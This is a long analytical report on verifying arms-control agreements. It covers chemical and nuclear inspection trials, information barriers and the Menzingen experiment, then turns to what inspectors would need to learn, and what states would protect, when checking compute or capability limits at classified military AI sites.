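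This conclusion relies partly on checks that the team only discussed. Its experts explained how X-rays, or a stethoscope that detects liquid, could usually distinguish a chemical munition from an explosive one, but West Germany's recommendations include practical trials of such equipment. The depot also had a few days' warning. In that time, a state with chemical weapons could remove protective suits and antidotes, though it would have more trouble disguising stunted vegetation or a purpose-built bunker.

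Other governments soon ran their own trials. The Conference on Disarmament (1990) report lists accounts of trial challenge inspections from the Soviet Union, East Germany, the Netherlands, Czechoslovakia and France, and a second from West Germany. The Soviet trial and one of the Czechoslovak trials took place at military facilities. According to the news chronology printed with Cooper's article, France chose an army ammunition depot that was "not particularly sensitive" and decided that more trials were necessary.

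Britain and Germany also carried out two practice inspections together. Unlike an entirely national trial, a joint one can test how hosts behave when the visitors include foreigners. CBW Events' *United Kingdom and the Chemical Weapons Convention negotiations*, a catalogue of documents, dates their joint report to February 1991. It also lists a British report from that June on practice inspections at civil chemical plants. Spain reported its own trial in June 1992, according to the Conference on Disarmament.

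Britain continued the exercises after the treaty took effect in 1997. In June 1999 it simulated a challenge inspection, which a defence minister called "the latest in a series of successful exercises" (Hansard, 1999). By 2002 Brazil, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Sweden, Switzerland and the United States had also held trials, and OPCW representatives had joined some of them.

Tucker points out that all these exercises used small teams of roughly ten people, while a large military or industrial site might need many more. Inspectors also ran into ordinary difficulties. In Brazil, some inspectors spoke Spanish but none spoke Portuguese, so they understood only about 75 per cent of what they heard. During a trial at a commercial chemical plant, dozens of vehicles left the site at a change of shift. The inspectors could not check them all, so they concentrated on tankers and large trucks carrying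 drums.

### The 2002 workshop

Participants in the Washington workshop talked through an inspection of a chemical complex in a fictional country, using a scenario written by a US Defense Department official. The workshop was a discussion rather than a trial, so it is useful as a record of what experienced people expected to go wrong.

The complex had about 50 buildings, and the OPCW sent 30 inspectors. The host government told all the workers except the site manager to stay at home, saying this would give the inspectors greater access. This did make it easier to move around, but it left almost nobody to interview, and the inspectors lost time when their escorts could not find the keys to several buildings.

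#### Briefings

A challenge inspection starts with a briefing, usually about three hours long, in which the hosts explain what happens at the site and anything that might look odd, such as large containers of chlorine. According to Tucker, chemical companies gave some of the best briefings during routine inspections, while the hosts of exercises at US military sites gave some of the worst because they tended to make them as uninformative as possible.

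A briefing that tells inspectors nothing is a poor way to protect a secret, because they will have to ask more questions during the inspection. Hosts can check every sentence of a briefing in advance, which they cannot do with answers given on the spot.

#### Five rooms out of 15

The fictional hosts opened only five of the research laboratory's 15 rooms, saying the building housed confidential work for government agencies. The five rooms were empty and dimly lit, with fume hoods (ventilated cabinets for working with dangerous chemicals).

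Random selection suited the British bunkers better than it suits laboratories because inspectors had no reason to prefer one bunker over another. Laboratory rooms differ, so inspectors who choose them by number make no use of what they could learn by looking.

But the workshop also saw a role for random selection among the rooms of a nuclear weapons facility, even though those rooms would not be alike either. The argument is that full access there would reveal too much about how the weapons are made, so inspectors have to accept a weaker check. The fictional case did not establish that the laboratory's secrets were as serious as that.

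#### Blinding software

The inspectors' main analytical instrument is a gas chromatograph-mass spectrometer, which separates the chemicals in a sample and compares each one's pattern with a library of known substances. The OPCW requires inspectors to run it with blinding software that has five levels, each withholding more than the last. At the highest level, a chemist learns only whether the sample contains Schedule 1 chemicals.

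The inspectors have to negotiate the level with the inspected state, and they cannot easily change it afterwards on the same machine. If a strict level gives a puzzling result, they need a second machine for a more detailed analysis. If they suspect a new agent, they also have to send a sample to an outside laboratory, because the software would not report it.

A wasted test is a serious loss because the team can do so few. Tucker reports an OPCW estimate that inspectors could realistically analyse at most two soil or wipe samples, two or three liquid samples and one or two waste-water samples on site, for a total of no more than seven. They need four to six hours to unpack and test the equipment. To be fairly sure of having the results when they leave, they should collect samples at least 48 hours before the inspection ends, which means within the first 36 hours of an 84-hour inspection.

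The fictional team asked to sample the suspicious drums too late. It gained access at 5 a.m. on a Sunday, so its 84 hours ran out at 5 p.m. on Wednesday, and the safe time for sampling ended at 5 p.m. on Monday. It did not ask until Wednesday. Even if the hosts had agreed, the inspectors might have had to leave before they had the results.

#### Few benefits for inspectors

Tucker concludes that managed access offers "few if any benefits to the inspection team". Only the inspected state asks for it, and inspectors naturally become suspicious when a state wants to restrict a lot. On this view, managed access should not be presented as a solution to the conflict between secrecy and inspection.

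Managed access helps inspectors only if it gets them into places that the state would otherwise have kept closed. Each measure reduces what they can learn, since a covered missile reveals less than an uncovered one. But the RAF was unlikely to let inspectors walk freely among nuclear weapons, and although the treaty forbids a state to refuse the inspection, inspectors cannot force open a bunker.

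By the end of the fictional inspection, the team had received some access to every building. It had found no Schedule 1 or 2 chemicals in its few samples but still had unanswered questions. The host's deputy foreign minister told the Executive Council that the inspection had been frivolous and abusive, and demanded compensation.

### How the Pentagon prepares secret sites

The US Defense Department has run a programme since 1990 to prepare its sites for arms inspectors. Its 2009 instruction, *DoD Treaty Inspection Readiness Program (DTIRP)*, divided the work among the department's agencies. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency managed the programme. It trained and equipped teams to advise military sites and private contractors that asked for help, and it analysed what foreign inspectors might learn under particular treaties.

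The National Security Agency helped with the security of information systems and operations. The Defense Intelligence Agency supplied research and analysis from all its sources, including studies of satellite images and published literature. Counterintelligence staff could join the assistance teams. The instruction also covered special access programmes, which are secret projects with stricter controls than ordinary classified work.

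At the munitions depot, for example, an assistance team might first review what the treaty lets inspectors do and where they could ask to go. It would then consider what an expert could infer from the missile's length, the paperwork beside it or the equipment in the workshop. Finally, it would help the depot decide what to cover, which route the escorts should take and what they should say.

This resembles Cooper's advice, but the American instruction is mainly about protecting the department's programmes, and it assigns guidance on treaty compliance to a separate office. Cooper wanted hosts to plan what they would show as carefully as what they would hide. A team that judges its work only by how little inspectors learn could easily produce the sort of briefing that workshop participants complained about.

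### What friendly exercises cannot test

Neither Cooper nor the West German report mentions a mock violation planted for inspectors to find. The trials they describe tested whether an honest state could answer inspectors' suspicions without revealing its secrets. To measure how often inspectors would detect cheating, the organisers would have had to hide dummy chemical shells at some sites and leave others clean, without telling the inspectors which. They could then have counted the missed shells and the false alarms.

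In a national trial, the hosts and the inspectors work for the same government. If the hosts show slightly too much, no rival learns anything, so they can give the inspectors more access than they would give foreigners.

In one British exercise, the person acting as the requesting state's observer played a hostile role, with an intelligence mission and a list of things to find out. The hosts responded by confining the observer to a small room throughout the inspection. The observer then called a press conference and angrily accused them of concealing essential information. Confining the observer protected the hosts' secrets but also gave the other side a reason to doubt the result.

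Hosts in real inspections can be difficult even at sites they have already declared. Smithson describes the first routine OPCW inspections in the United States, in 1997. When the inspectors brought the wrong electrical adapter, their American escorts refused to lend them one or let them buy one at a nearby shop, because it would not have been approved equipment. On another occasion, officials turned back equipment because the name of the tape sealing it didn't match the inspection documents.

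In a more serious dispute, the inspectors wanted to tag enough chemical munitions to check the American stockpile as it was destroyed. The Americans proposed tagging only two in each storage building, and the two sides settled on three. The Americans then held to three even in buildings that contained two different chemical agents, where Smithson thinks the inspectors needed at least six. Her account relies partly on anonymous interviews. She also reports that both sides later conceded mistakes and that the United States became more cooperative on some later inspections. But the United States had openly declared these weapons, and hosts would have much more reason to obstruct a challenge inspection at a secret site.

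A cheating state could also follow the British advice by preparing the site, deciding what it must hide, behaving pleasantly and offering the inspectors a choice of rooms. It would then look to the inspectors much like an honest state with military secrets. Watching the staff's reactions, as the West German team did, would help mainly against a state that had prepared badly.

A state might also keep inspectors out of the building that matters. According to Tucker, a violator would almost certainly do this if the building contained filled chemical munitions, because refusal would do it less political damage than discovery. Workshop participants therefore expected inspectors to find suspicious inconsistencies at best, not the weapons. The hosts in the British and German trials never had to choose between refusal and discovery, so their cooperation is a poor guide to what a guilty state would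 do.

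## How have nuclear inspectors checked an object that is itself secret?

At the munitions depot, soldiers can put a tarpaulin over the missile because the inspectors are looking for nerve agent. Inspectors who want to confirm that a state is dismantling nuclear warheads have a harder job, because they can't tell whether a covered object is a warhead and may learn how to build one if they see it uncovered. The defence ministry's translation model poses a similar problem.

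A government willing to show a warhead's design to foreign inspectors may still have no legal right to do so. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) forbids the nuclear-weapon states to help other countries make nuclear weapons, so revealing the design would break the treaty.

### What an ordinary detector would reveal

Nuclear weapons contain plutonium or uranium, which give off gamma rays and neutrons. Some of this radiation escapes from the warhead and passes through any cover hung over it, so an inspector with a detector can still take readings from a shrouded warhead.

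Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment measured several of its own warheads in the early 2000s, including the Trident warhead then in service. *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, a 2010 history of such research by Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, reports that fairly simple instruments could detect the nuclear material from outside, though often only from within a few metres. In some cases, more precise instruments could also estimate the material's mass and arrangement. The British concluded that someone might be able to work out the design from the raw readings.

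### How an information barrier works

An information barrier is a device that measures something secret and shows inspectors only an agreed result. For a warhead component in a sealed container, it works in four steps:

1. A sensor beside the container records the radiation that comes out.
2. A processor in a closed unit uses the readings to work out what the two sides want to know, such as the mass of plutonium.
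3. The processor compares the answer with a threshold that both sides have agreed in advance.
4. A green light comes on if the answer meets the threshold, and a red light if it does not. The unit then deletes the readings.

Suppose the threshold is one kilogram of plutonium and the container holds three. The inspectors see a green light and learn only that the container holds at least one kilogram, since 1.1 kilograms would have given the same result. If the light were red, they would not know whether the container was empty or held 900 grams.

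The threshold has to stay fixed. If inspectors could reset it after every reading, each reading would halve the range of possible masses, and ten would narrow it to about a thousandth of the original. The host also has to give some indication of the mass before the two sides can set a threshold. Without one, a barrier cannot test for a minimum mass, as Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) pointed out in a joint paper on their experiments.

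The blinding software on the OPCW's chemical analysers follows the same principle of measuring in full and reporting in part.

A barrier of this kind tests attributes, general properties that a warhead component should have. A barrier could instead compare the readings with a template, the stored radiation signature of a particular type of warhead. A plain lump of plutonium should be less likely to pass a template test than an attribute test. But the signature is itself secret, and inspectors would first need to know that the warhead used to record it was genuine.

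### The Trilateral Initiative

From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked on a way for the agency to check material from dismantled weapons, in a project called the Trilateral Initiative. Their experts reviewed the available methods of measuring plutonium, including those the IAEA already used in countries without nuclear weapons. All of these methods could reveal weapon secrets if inspectors saw the raw data, so the experts decided to build an information barrier.

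The experts first had to decide what they wanted the inspections to prove. The least ambitious option was to wait until the states had turned the material into forms that revealed nothing secret. The most ambitious was to follow each warhead from the moment it came off its missile. The experts chose to accept material in its secret form without trying to establish that it came from a warhead, so even a perfect device would not have shown that either country had dismantled a weapon.

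The barrier tested three attributes:

- The container holds plutonium.
- The ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is 0.1 or less. These are two forms of the metal, and a low ratio distinguishes weapons-grade plutonium from the kind typical of power reactors.
- The mass is above a minimum agreed for the particular facility.

A gamma-ray instrument checked the first two, and a neutron counter helped to measure the mass. The experts built a prototype and demonstrated it.

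In September 2002 Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director-general, told its member states the experts had agreed that these methods could let the agency verify "any form of fissile material" without disclosing secrets. Fissile material includes highly enriched uranium, but Cliff and colleagues report that the project did no particular work on uranium. In their summary, the experts claim success only for plutonium, which seems the safer conclusion. Their full technical report remains confidential.

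The two governments ended the project that year without bringing it into force. The United States wanted to submit whole pits, the plutonium cores of its weapons, while Russia wanted to melt its pits into two-kilogram balls first. Russia's representative at the IAEA could not get Moscow's permission to negotiate an agreement, and new administrations in both countries had other priorities. The experts also had not decided what would happen after a red light, including whether inspectors could still accept the other containers in the store.

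### The UK-Norway exercises

In 2007 Britain and Norway began the UK-Norway Initiative, a study of how a country without nuclear weapons could help verify that such weapons had been dismantled. The two countries said that no nuclear-weapon state had tried such work with a non-nuclear one before. VERTIC, a London research group where Cliff and colleagues worked, took part as an independent observer.

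The two countries swapped roles. Norwegians played the hosts, from Torland, a fictional nuclear-weapon state that had promised to dismantle its ten "Odin" bombs. The British played inspectors from Luvania, which had no nuclear weapons. The swap let each side see the problem from the other's position and reduced the risk that British experts would give away real secrets, as they might have done if they had played the hosts. The mock bomb contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium.

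#### The first visit

In December 2008 the inspectors toured the mock weapons laboratory in Norway and negotiated what they could do there. They asked to use the information barrier on the bomb before the hosts put it in a container. Doing so would have given better evidence that the container held the bomb. The hosts refused because they suspected that the inspectors wanted a longer look at the bomb's shape, and the inspectors admitted that this was part of their reason for asking.

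#### The dismantlement

The inspectors returned in June 2009 to follow one bomb through several days of dismantlement. Torland's staff searched the inspectors with a metal detector and took their phones and watches. They issued numbered notepads and read the notes before releasing them. They covered sensitive tools and marked areas that the inspectors could not enter.

The inspectors never saw the bomb taken apart. They first checked the rooms for radioactive material and sealed possible exits. To make each seal hard to replace without being noticed, they added glitter in glue, photographed the random pattern and later compared it with a new photograph. They monitored the people, equipment and containers that went in or out, except for the sealed containers that the hosts said held the bomb or its parts.

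At agreed points, the inspectors used the information barrier on the container that was supposed to hold the bomb's core. The barrier's detector sent readings to a battery-powered unit with a green light and a red one. Britain and Norway had each built a prototype from a shared design. The inspectors checked the other containers with ordinary radiation detectors, because an empty container would reveal nothing secret.

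The inspectors used the barrier four times and got a green light each time. They reported high confidence that the objects Torland had declared went through the dismantlement process. Torland's team was satisfied that it had protected its secrets.

#### What went wrong

The hosts had so few staff that the inspectors at times outnumbered them and took measurements without supervision. The two sides had agreed that Torland's staff would take all the measurements, but after a misunderstanding the inspectors took them all, so the hosts lost control of one of their main protections.

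Some seals peeled off the painted walls, and vehicles were almost impossible to seal properly. The inspectors also could not seal the covered tools, because the hosts needed them for the dismantlement, and a cover could have hidden a radioactive source or a container for smuggling out material.

The exercise also did not solve the initialisation problem, which is how to establish that the object at the start of the process is a real warhead. In a real inspection, a barrier like this one could show only that a container held plutonium. Norwegian reviewers had already described how a state could cheat by removing some of the nuclear material before the first measurement or by building a dummy that emits similar radiation. Torland offered documents with serial numbers, dates and signatures, but a host can forge those.

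The inspectors could therefore be confident that they were following the same object through the building, but Norway and the United Kingdom accepted that none of the checks could confirm that it was an Odin bomb.

Nobody tried to cheat, unlike in some American exercises of the 1960s. The two countries had tested the barriers beforehand, but all four readings in the exercise were of containers that held the cobalt, so a device that always showed a green light would have given the same results.

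Britain and Norway held another exercise in 2010 on how the host's security measures affect inspections. They concluded that people developing verification methods must account for the host's security requirements (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015). In the slides *Technical Challenges in Nuclear Disarmament Verification*, the British official Chambers (2020) describes a barrier that gives yes-or-no answers on whether material is of the right grade and in a substantial quantity. Such a barrier would exclude the cobalt, but a dummy with enough weapons-grade plutonium could still pass.

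### Can both sides trust the same device?

The host of a warhead inspection has to be sure that the barrier does not store or transmit secret readings, and specialists call the host's checks certification. The inspectors have to be sure that the host has not rigged the light and that it depends on what is in the container. Specialists call the inspectors' checks authentication, although some writers also use that word for proving that a warhead is real.

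These needs conflict because whoever handles the device last could have altered it. The host may fear a hidden transmitter if the inspectors bring the device, and the inspectors may fear a hidden switch that turns the light green if the host supplies it. Showing the inspectors more of the data would make such a switch easier to detect, but the barrier exists to keep that data from them.

In the 2009 exercise, Torland supplied the equipment for use inside the secure area, and the players only pretended to certify and authenticate it. The design still allowed some checks. The parts were ordinary commercial electronics, and before a measurement the inspectors could ask the host to swap a module and then examine the one removed. After the measurement, they could examine every module except the one that processed the data. The host had good reason to keep that module because it had handled the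 secret readings, but the same module also controlled which light came on.

#### Choosing between identical copies

The Trilateral Initiative considered two solutions. The IAEA could build the device and let the states review it, but the review might take 18 months. Or the states could build several copies, and the IAEA could take away a sample to examine while keeping the rest under seal. The experts thought the second was more workable.

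This works best if the inspectors choose at random. Suppose the host supplies ten devices that are meant to be identical. The inspectors pick one to use on the warhead and five others to take apart. If the host has rigged one of the ten, the inspectors have a 10 per cent chance of using it and a 50 per cent chance of taking it apart. Rigging more devices makes discovery more likely.

The method also protects the host. The five devices that the inspectors take apart have never been near a warhead, so they contain no secret readings, and the host can keep the device that measured the warhead.

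But random choice doesn't help if all ten devices contain the same altered chip. The inspectors then have to recognise the alteration when they take the others apart, and a government could put a great deal of skill and money into hiding it. The inspectors also need reliable seals to show that nobody has changed the chosen device before they use it.

Simple devices are easier to check, which is one reason Chambers favours them. But a simple device that detects only radioactive material is also easier to fool with a dummy. Britain and Norway found that their barrier became more complex as they added functions, and each addition gives both sides more to inspect.

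### The Menzingen experiment

Inspectors can avoid some of these problems by checking that a place contains no nuclear weapons. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) tested this on 8 March 2023 at a former Swiss air defence site near Menzingen. *Menzingen Verification Experiment* (Podvig, 2023) describes an imagined agreement under which the United States and Russia would move their non-strategic nuclear weapons (broadly, the shorter-range ones) away from bases where the weapons could be loaded onto aircraft or missiles. Inspectors would then check that the storage sites at those bases were empty.

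UNIDIR organised the experiment with the Swiss armed forces, Princeton University and other partners. Six people played the inspectors, six the hosts and six the observers. The site had 32 hardened bunkers.

#### Finding the right buildings

The hosts supplied a site plan showing which buildings could store nuclear weapons and which were auxiliary buildings that could not. The inspectors walked around the site to check the plan and found several structures that were not on it. One was an underground bunker that the hosts said belonged to the launch control system. The hosts refused to open it, so the inspectors measured and photographed its door, which looked the same as those on the weapons bunkers.

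Podvig concludes that inspectors should be able to enter any building inside the perimeter, with sensitive equipment covered. He also says that inspections rarely uncover a violation directly, and that the most reliable sign of one has been a state's unwillingness to cooperate. However, the Menzingen hosts refused access because their script required it, and an honest state might have its own reasons to refuse, so refusal is at best a reason to investigate further.

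The inspectors then chose two weapons bunkers to search. The hosts had assigned every object in the bunkers to a category that determined how the inspectors could check it. For example, the inspectors could open some boxes but had to use radiation detectors on others.

The participants also tried simpler checks. One inspector partly lifted a large box and judged that it weighed less than 100 kilograms, which made a nuclear weapon inside very unlikely. A host tapped on a metal container, and it sounded empty.

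#### The radiation tests

The organisers placed a closed container in each of four more bunkers for radiation tests. Two containers held radioactive material and two were empty, and the inspectors did not know which were which. Unlike the British and German trials of the CWC rules, this exercise tested whether inspectors could tell the difference, though four containers are too few to give a reliable error rate.

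| Test | What the container held | Alarm limit (counts) | Reading (counts) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrons | A neutron source | 28 | 4,485 | Correct alarm |
| Neutrons | Nothing | 28 | 45 | False alarm |
| Gamma rays | Depleted uranium | 52 | 1,744 | Correct alarm |
| Gamma rays | Nothing | 146 | 130 | Correctly cleared |

The gamma-ray device checked separately for plutonium and uranium. The table gives its uranium figures for the container with uranium and its plutonium figures for the empty container, which nearly set off a second false alarm.

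The neutron test shows how such a mistake can happen. Some neutrons are present everywhere, so the inspectors first measured the background just outside the bunker and got 13 counts in 150 seconds. Because random variation sometimes gives an empty container a higher reading, they set the threshold at the background plus four times its square root, 13 + 4√13, or 28 after rounding up. The empty container gave 45 counts, which was above the threshold.

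After the organisers had removed all the radioactive sources, the reading in the same bunker was only 1.5 counts. The extra neutrons had almost certainly come through the wall from the source in the next bunker. If the inspectors had been able to move the container out and measure the background inside the bunker, both readings would have included those neutrons and the alarm would not have sounded.

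As a result, the inspectors had to report that they could not confirm the absence of nuclear weapons, even though there were none. The source next door was there only for the experiment, so this particular error might be unlikely at a real base, but a real base could have other sources of background radiation.

A dishonest host could produce the opposite error. If it hid a source near the detector during the background measurement and raised the count to 100, the alarm limit would rise to 140. The host could then remove the source, and a weapon that gave 120 counts would pass.

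The experiment did not test whether inspectors could authenticate the detectors, so it does not show whether they would notice a detector that the host had rigged to miss a weapon.

### Why absence is easier to show than identity

To confirm that an object is a particular kind of warhead, inspectors need a test that real warheads pass and dummies fail. More detailed tests depend more on the secret design. Inspectors can confirm that a container holds no warhead just by showing that it lacks something every warhead must have, such as a certain amount of plutonium or uranium. Even the full readings from an empty container contain no weapon secrets.

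The two sides don't have to tell each other what their weapons contain, as long as they agree on a test that each believes would detect the other's. Under New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, if the host declared that an object on a missile was non-nuclear, inspectors could measure neutrons near it. By accepting this test, each government implied that it expected the other's warheads to contain plutonium.

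A host can cheat in an identity test by presenting a dummy that imitates a warhead, but in an absence test it has to hide a real one, perhaps behind material that blocks radiation. New START dealt with this by not allowing containers during the measurement. The gamma-ray device at Menzingen instead used a separate radioactive source to estimate how much radiation each container blocked, and would report an inconclusive result if a container blocked too much.

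Inspectors at an AI site could face both kinds of question, identity and absence. They might have to confirm that a recorded run produced the ministry's translation model, and also that the same chips did not carry out an undeclared run. Unlike an empty bunker, a working data centre may have spent the year on other secret work, and inspectors would have to rule out a large training run without learning what that work was.

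An absence test also applies only to the place inspectors check. Podvig's proposal relies on the fact that nuclear weapons normally need guarded storage with distinctive features, and that both governments already know where most of it is. Confirming that a whole country had no nuclear weapons would be far harder and, in his view, would require opening virtually any facility to challenge inspection.

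## What would inspectors need to learn at a classified AI site, and what would the state protect?

The United States already runs commercial AI models on its secret military networks. Most of what the government has announced involves running finished models rather than training new ones, so an agreement to limit training would not cover it.

### AI on secret networks

In May 2026 the US War Department, formerly the Defense Department, announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, to deploy AI on its classified networks. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists the purposes as warfighting, intelligence and "enterprise operations" (roughly, office work). It names two network levels, Impact Level 6 and Impact Level 7. Level 6 stores and processes information classified up to secret, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes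 deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026), and Level 7 handles more restricted data.

One known use is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines battlefield data to help staff choose targets. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) cites an American official's statement that US forces used Maven in strikes on 13,000 targets in Iran over 38 days. Maven's users worked with Anthropic's Claude until the department fell out with Anthropic over the company's conditions on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and have since moved to models including OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. According to a senior official cited in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), the department had moved about 90 per cent of its classified work off Anthropic's models by September. An inspector's January list of the models on these networks would have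 been out of date by the autumn.

CoreWeave, which rents chips to AI developers, plans to run its platform inside data centres that the government has accredited for its most closely held intelligence, with the contractor Leidos handling security (Constantin 2026, *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*). Other sites are hard to classify as commercial or military. When a lawsuit accused AI data centres in Mississippi of operating illegally and polluting the area, the Justice Department replied that national security required them (Terrill 2026, *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury*). The government could make the same argument to foreign inspectors.

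Nearly all of this evidence is American. Even the analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai is about American deployments and draws on American announcements and news reports. China and most other states disclose much less about their classified systems, so the American examples show what armed forces can do with commercial models, not what every state does. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues assume that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for sensitive work, and try to design checks that would still be acceptable. That seems a safe assumption, although it leaves open which states would train their own models.

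### Running a model and training one

The American agreements are about deployment. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud service that includes the company's safety software and staff with security clearance. Intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a new agreement. The military can use such a service without training a model itself, because the company has already trained one.

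A finished model can use secret documents without storing them in its weights. In retrieval, software searches a secure library for relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the user's question. Fortune (2026) describes this as separating the model's knowledge from the information it looks up. Retrieval doesn't change the weights, so an inspector who examined them afterwards would find no trace of the documents.

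Training on those documents would put some of their content into the weights. The Pentagon plans to let companies train military versions of their models this way, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*. The article summarises an MIT Technology Review report based on a US defence official's account. The companies would bring a copy of a model into an accredited data centre and train it on material such as surveillance reports and battlefield assessments. The Pentagon intends to try unclassified data first, such as commercial satellite images.

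Training of this sort might use very little compute. A common estimate is that training takes six operations (FLOP) per weight for each token (a word or part of a word). If the military trains a model with 100 billion weights on 10 billion tokens, equivalent to several million thousand-word documents, the run takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹⁰, or 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is less than a thousandth of a 10²⁵ FLOP threshold.

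An agreement would therefore have to say whether the compute used to train the original model counts toward the threshold. If it does, almost any military version of a leading commercial model would exceed the threshold, however little compute the military added. If it doesn't, states would have to declare very few of these versions, and the agreement would not cover the training that puts military secrets into the weights. The defence ministry's translation model, trained on 10,000 chips for 90 days, would exceed the threshold either way.

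### What inspectors would need to know

States could limit the number of chips at a site, the compute of a training run, or what a model can do. The table shows which of a state's secrets inspectors would need to learn, at least in part, to check each limit.

| Possible secret | To check a chip limit | To check a compute limit | To check a capability rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location and layout | Yes | Yes | Only if testing takes place on site |
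| Number and type of chips | Yes | Yes | No |
| Networking | Only if the limit applies to linked chips | Yes, to see which chips worked together | No |
| Schedule | No | Yes | Dates of tests and updates |
| Training data | No | The amount, but perhaps not the content | Possibly the content |
| Code | No | Enough to show what the chips were doing | Safety filters and connected tools |
| Weights | No | Enough to link the model to the run | Yes, or at least a way to question the model |
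| Military purpose | No | Inspectors may infer it | Test results may reveal it |

A capability rule would expose fewer physical secrets than the other two, because inspectors could query a model from another building. But what they learned would be more damaging. A state can replace a data hall if a rival learns its layout, but a rival that learns what information a military model contains, or which inputs make it give wrong answers, may be able to use that for as long as the model is in service.

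### Counting chips

If an agreement limited a site to 10,000 advanced chips, inspectors would need access to every hall that could hold them, and would have to count the chips and identify their type. If the limit applied to a cluster instead of a building, they would also need to trace the network cables. They would not need to know what any chip had calculated.

The state would have to reveal roughly how much computing power the site has. It would also have to show inspectors some of the layout, which could help an attacker. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes how Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East on 1 March 2026. Iran's state media claimed the Bahrain centre was a target because it supported American military and intelligence operations. Disabling the cooling or the electrical transformers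 can take a large cluster offline, so a state would have good reason to keep inspectors away from both.

A site's location is harder to keep secret. Data centres are costly to conceal, as Brookings notes, and a rival with satellites has probably already found the large ones. A small classified hall inside a commercial building is easier to hide, because people may know about the building without knowing that the hall exists.

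Managed access would suit a chip count well. The host could turn off the screens, cover equipment other than the chips, and lead inspectors along a route that avoided the generators. It could also offer random selective access to the servers. The 10,000 chips might sit in 1,250 servers, eight to each. If the host had put extra chips in 125 of those servers and inspectors opened 50 at random, they would have about a 0.5% chance of missing every altered server. Sampling servers would not find chips in a hall that the host had left off the plan, so inspectors would also need to check the building.

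A state could reduce the exposure by keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites, which Harack and colleagues list as good practice where possible. Inspectors counting chips in a separate building, for example, would not have to walk past a command centre.

### Measuring a run

To check how much compute a run used, inspectors need to know how many chips took part, how fast they worked and for how long. They also need to know which chips worked together, and whether those chips were training a model or running one.

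At a small site, a chip count may be enough. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second performs about 1.3 × 10²² in a year, so a site with fewer than about 790 of them could not reach 10²⁵ FLOP in a year. Inspectors would have to allow for a host that got more out of its chips, and at 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip, the limit would fall to about 320. They could clear a site with fewer chips than that without reading its logs.

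This depends on the training run staying at one site. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that developers will be able to train a large model across several data centres with little loss of efficiency. If they can, inspectors would need to know whether small sites were exchanging data.

At a larger site, inspectors could use electricity consumption to estimate an upper limit on computation without seeing any of the training data. Suppose the ministry's cluster draws 12 megawatts at full load, and a meter outside the hall shows an average of 3 megawatts over the 90 days. The chips probably did no more than about a quarter of the work they could have done, or 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, unless the operator had found a more efficient way to run them.

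But if the meter showed 12 megawatts, inspectors would not know whether the electricity was powering a training run or something else, such as a busy translation service. This ambiguity may become more common. Brookings cites the International Energy Agency's view that AI energy use has "shifted decisively from training to inference" (the running of finished models), but it also cites a 2025 report by the Electric Power Research Institute and Epoch AI that found the trend unclear.

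To check a compute limit, inspectors would then need evidence of what the chips had been doing, such as logs, and that evidence could begin to reveal the content of the work. Logs can show the schedule, and a run that began the week after a rival moved its troops may suggest why the ministry wanted it. Code can reveal methods that let the ministry train a better model with the same chips.

A state that wants to keep the size of its model secret cannot safely disclose both the total training compute and the number of training tokens. The ministry's run took 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the ministry disclosed that figure and also that it had trained on 10¹³ tokens, anyone could divide the compute by six times the number of tokens and estimate that the model has about 520 billion weights.

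Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not reliably verify rules on data-centre computation today, but could after about five years of serious effort. Their forecast depends on equipment and institutions that states have yet to build. Verifying a limit on chips would require much less new equipment and far fewer new institutions.

### Testing a model

States might instead agree to ban military models that can carry out a cyberattack on a power grid by themselves. Inspectors would need to question the model or study its weights, and confirm that it was the one in use. They would also need to know which safety filters and other software were connected to it, because a filter can block answers the model would otherwise give, and other software can let the model act on its answers.

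Inspectors would need information that governments and companies already keep from the public. Fudan University notes that secrecy clauses may prevent companies from explaining how they deploy their models, how users phrase instructions, and whether anyone has adjusted the safety filters. The US military's wish for a model with "minimal refusal rates" became public only through a lawsuit over government records, as Biddle (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*. Inspectors would test early on which requests a model refuses, but the results would also show a rival what the military wants to do with the model.

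A model trained on secrets may repeat them. Aalok Mehta, who directs the Wadhwani AI Center, warned that one could reveal an agent's name to military users without the right clearance, according to myportal.gr's *Πεντάγωνο*. Punto Informatico's *Il Pentagono vuole modelli AI addestrati con dati militari* describes an outside leak as unlikely because the Pentagon's systems have no internet connection. But an inspector allowed to question the model wouldn't need one, and might learn a secret without asking for it directly. For example, a request to translate an ambiguous sentence could produce a term that appears only in intercepted messages.

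The model can also produce a secret that was not in its sources. A speaker quoted in MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* described a hypothetical system that could use maintenance schedules, supplies and deployments to work out which units would soon be unready to fight. He sells security products, so he has an interest in the problem, but it is plausible. A host that removed every secret document before an inspection still could not be sure what the model's answers would reveal.

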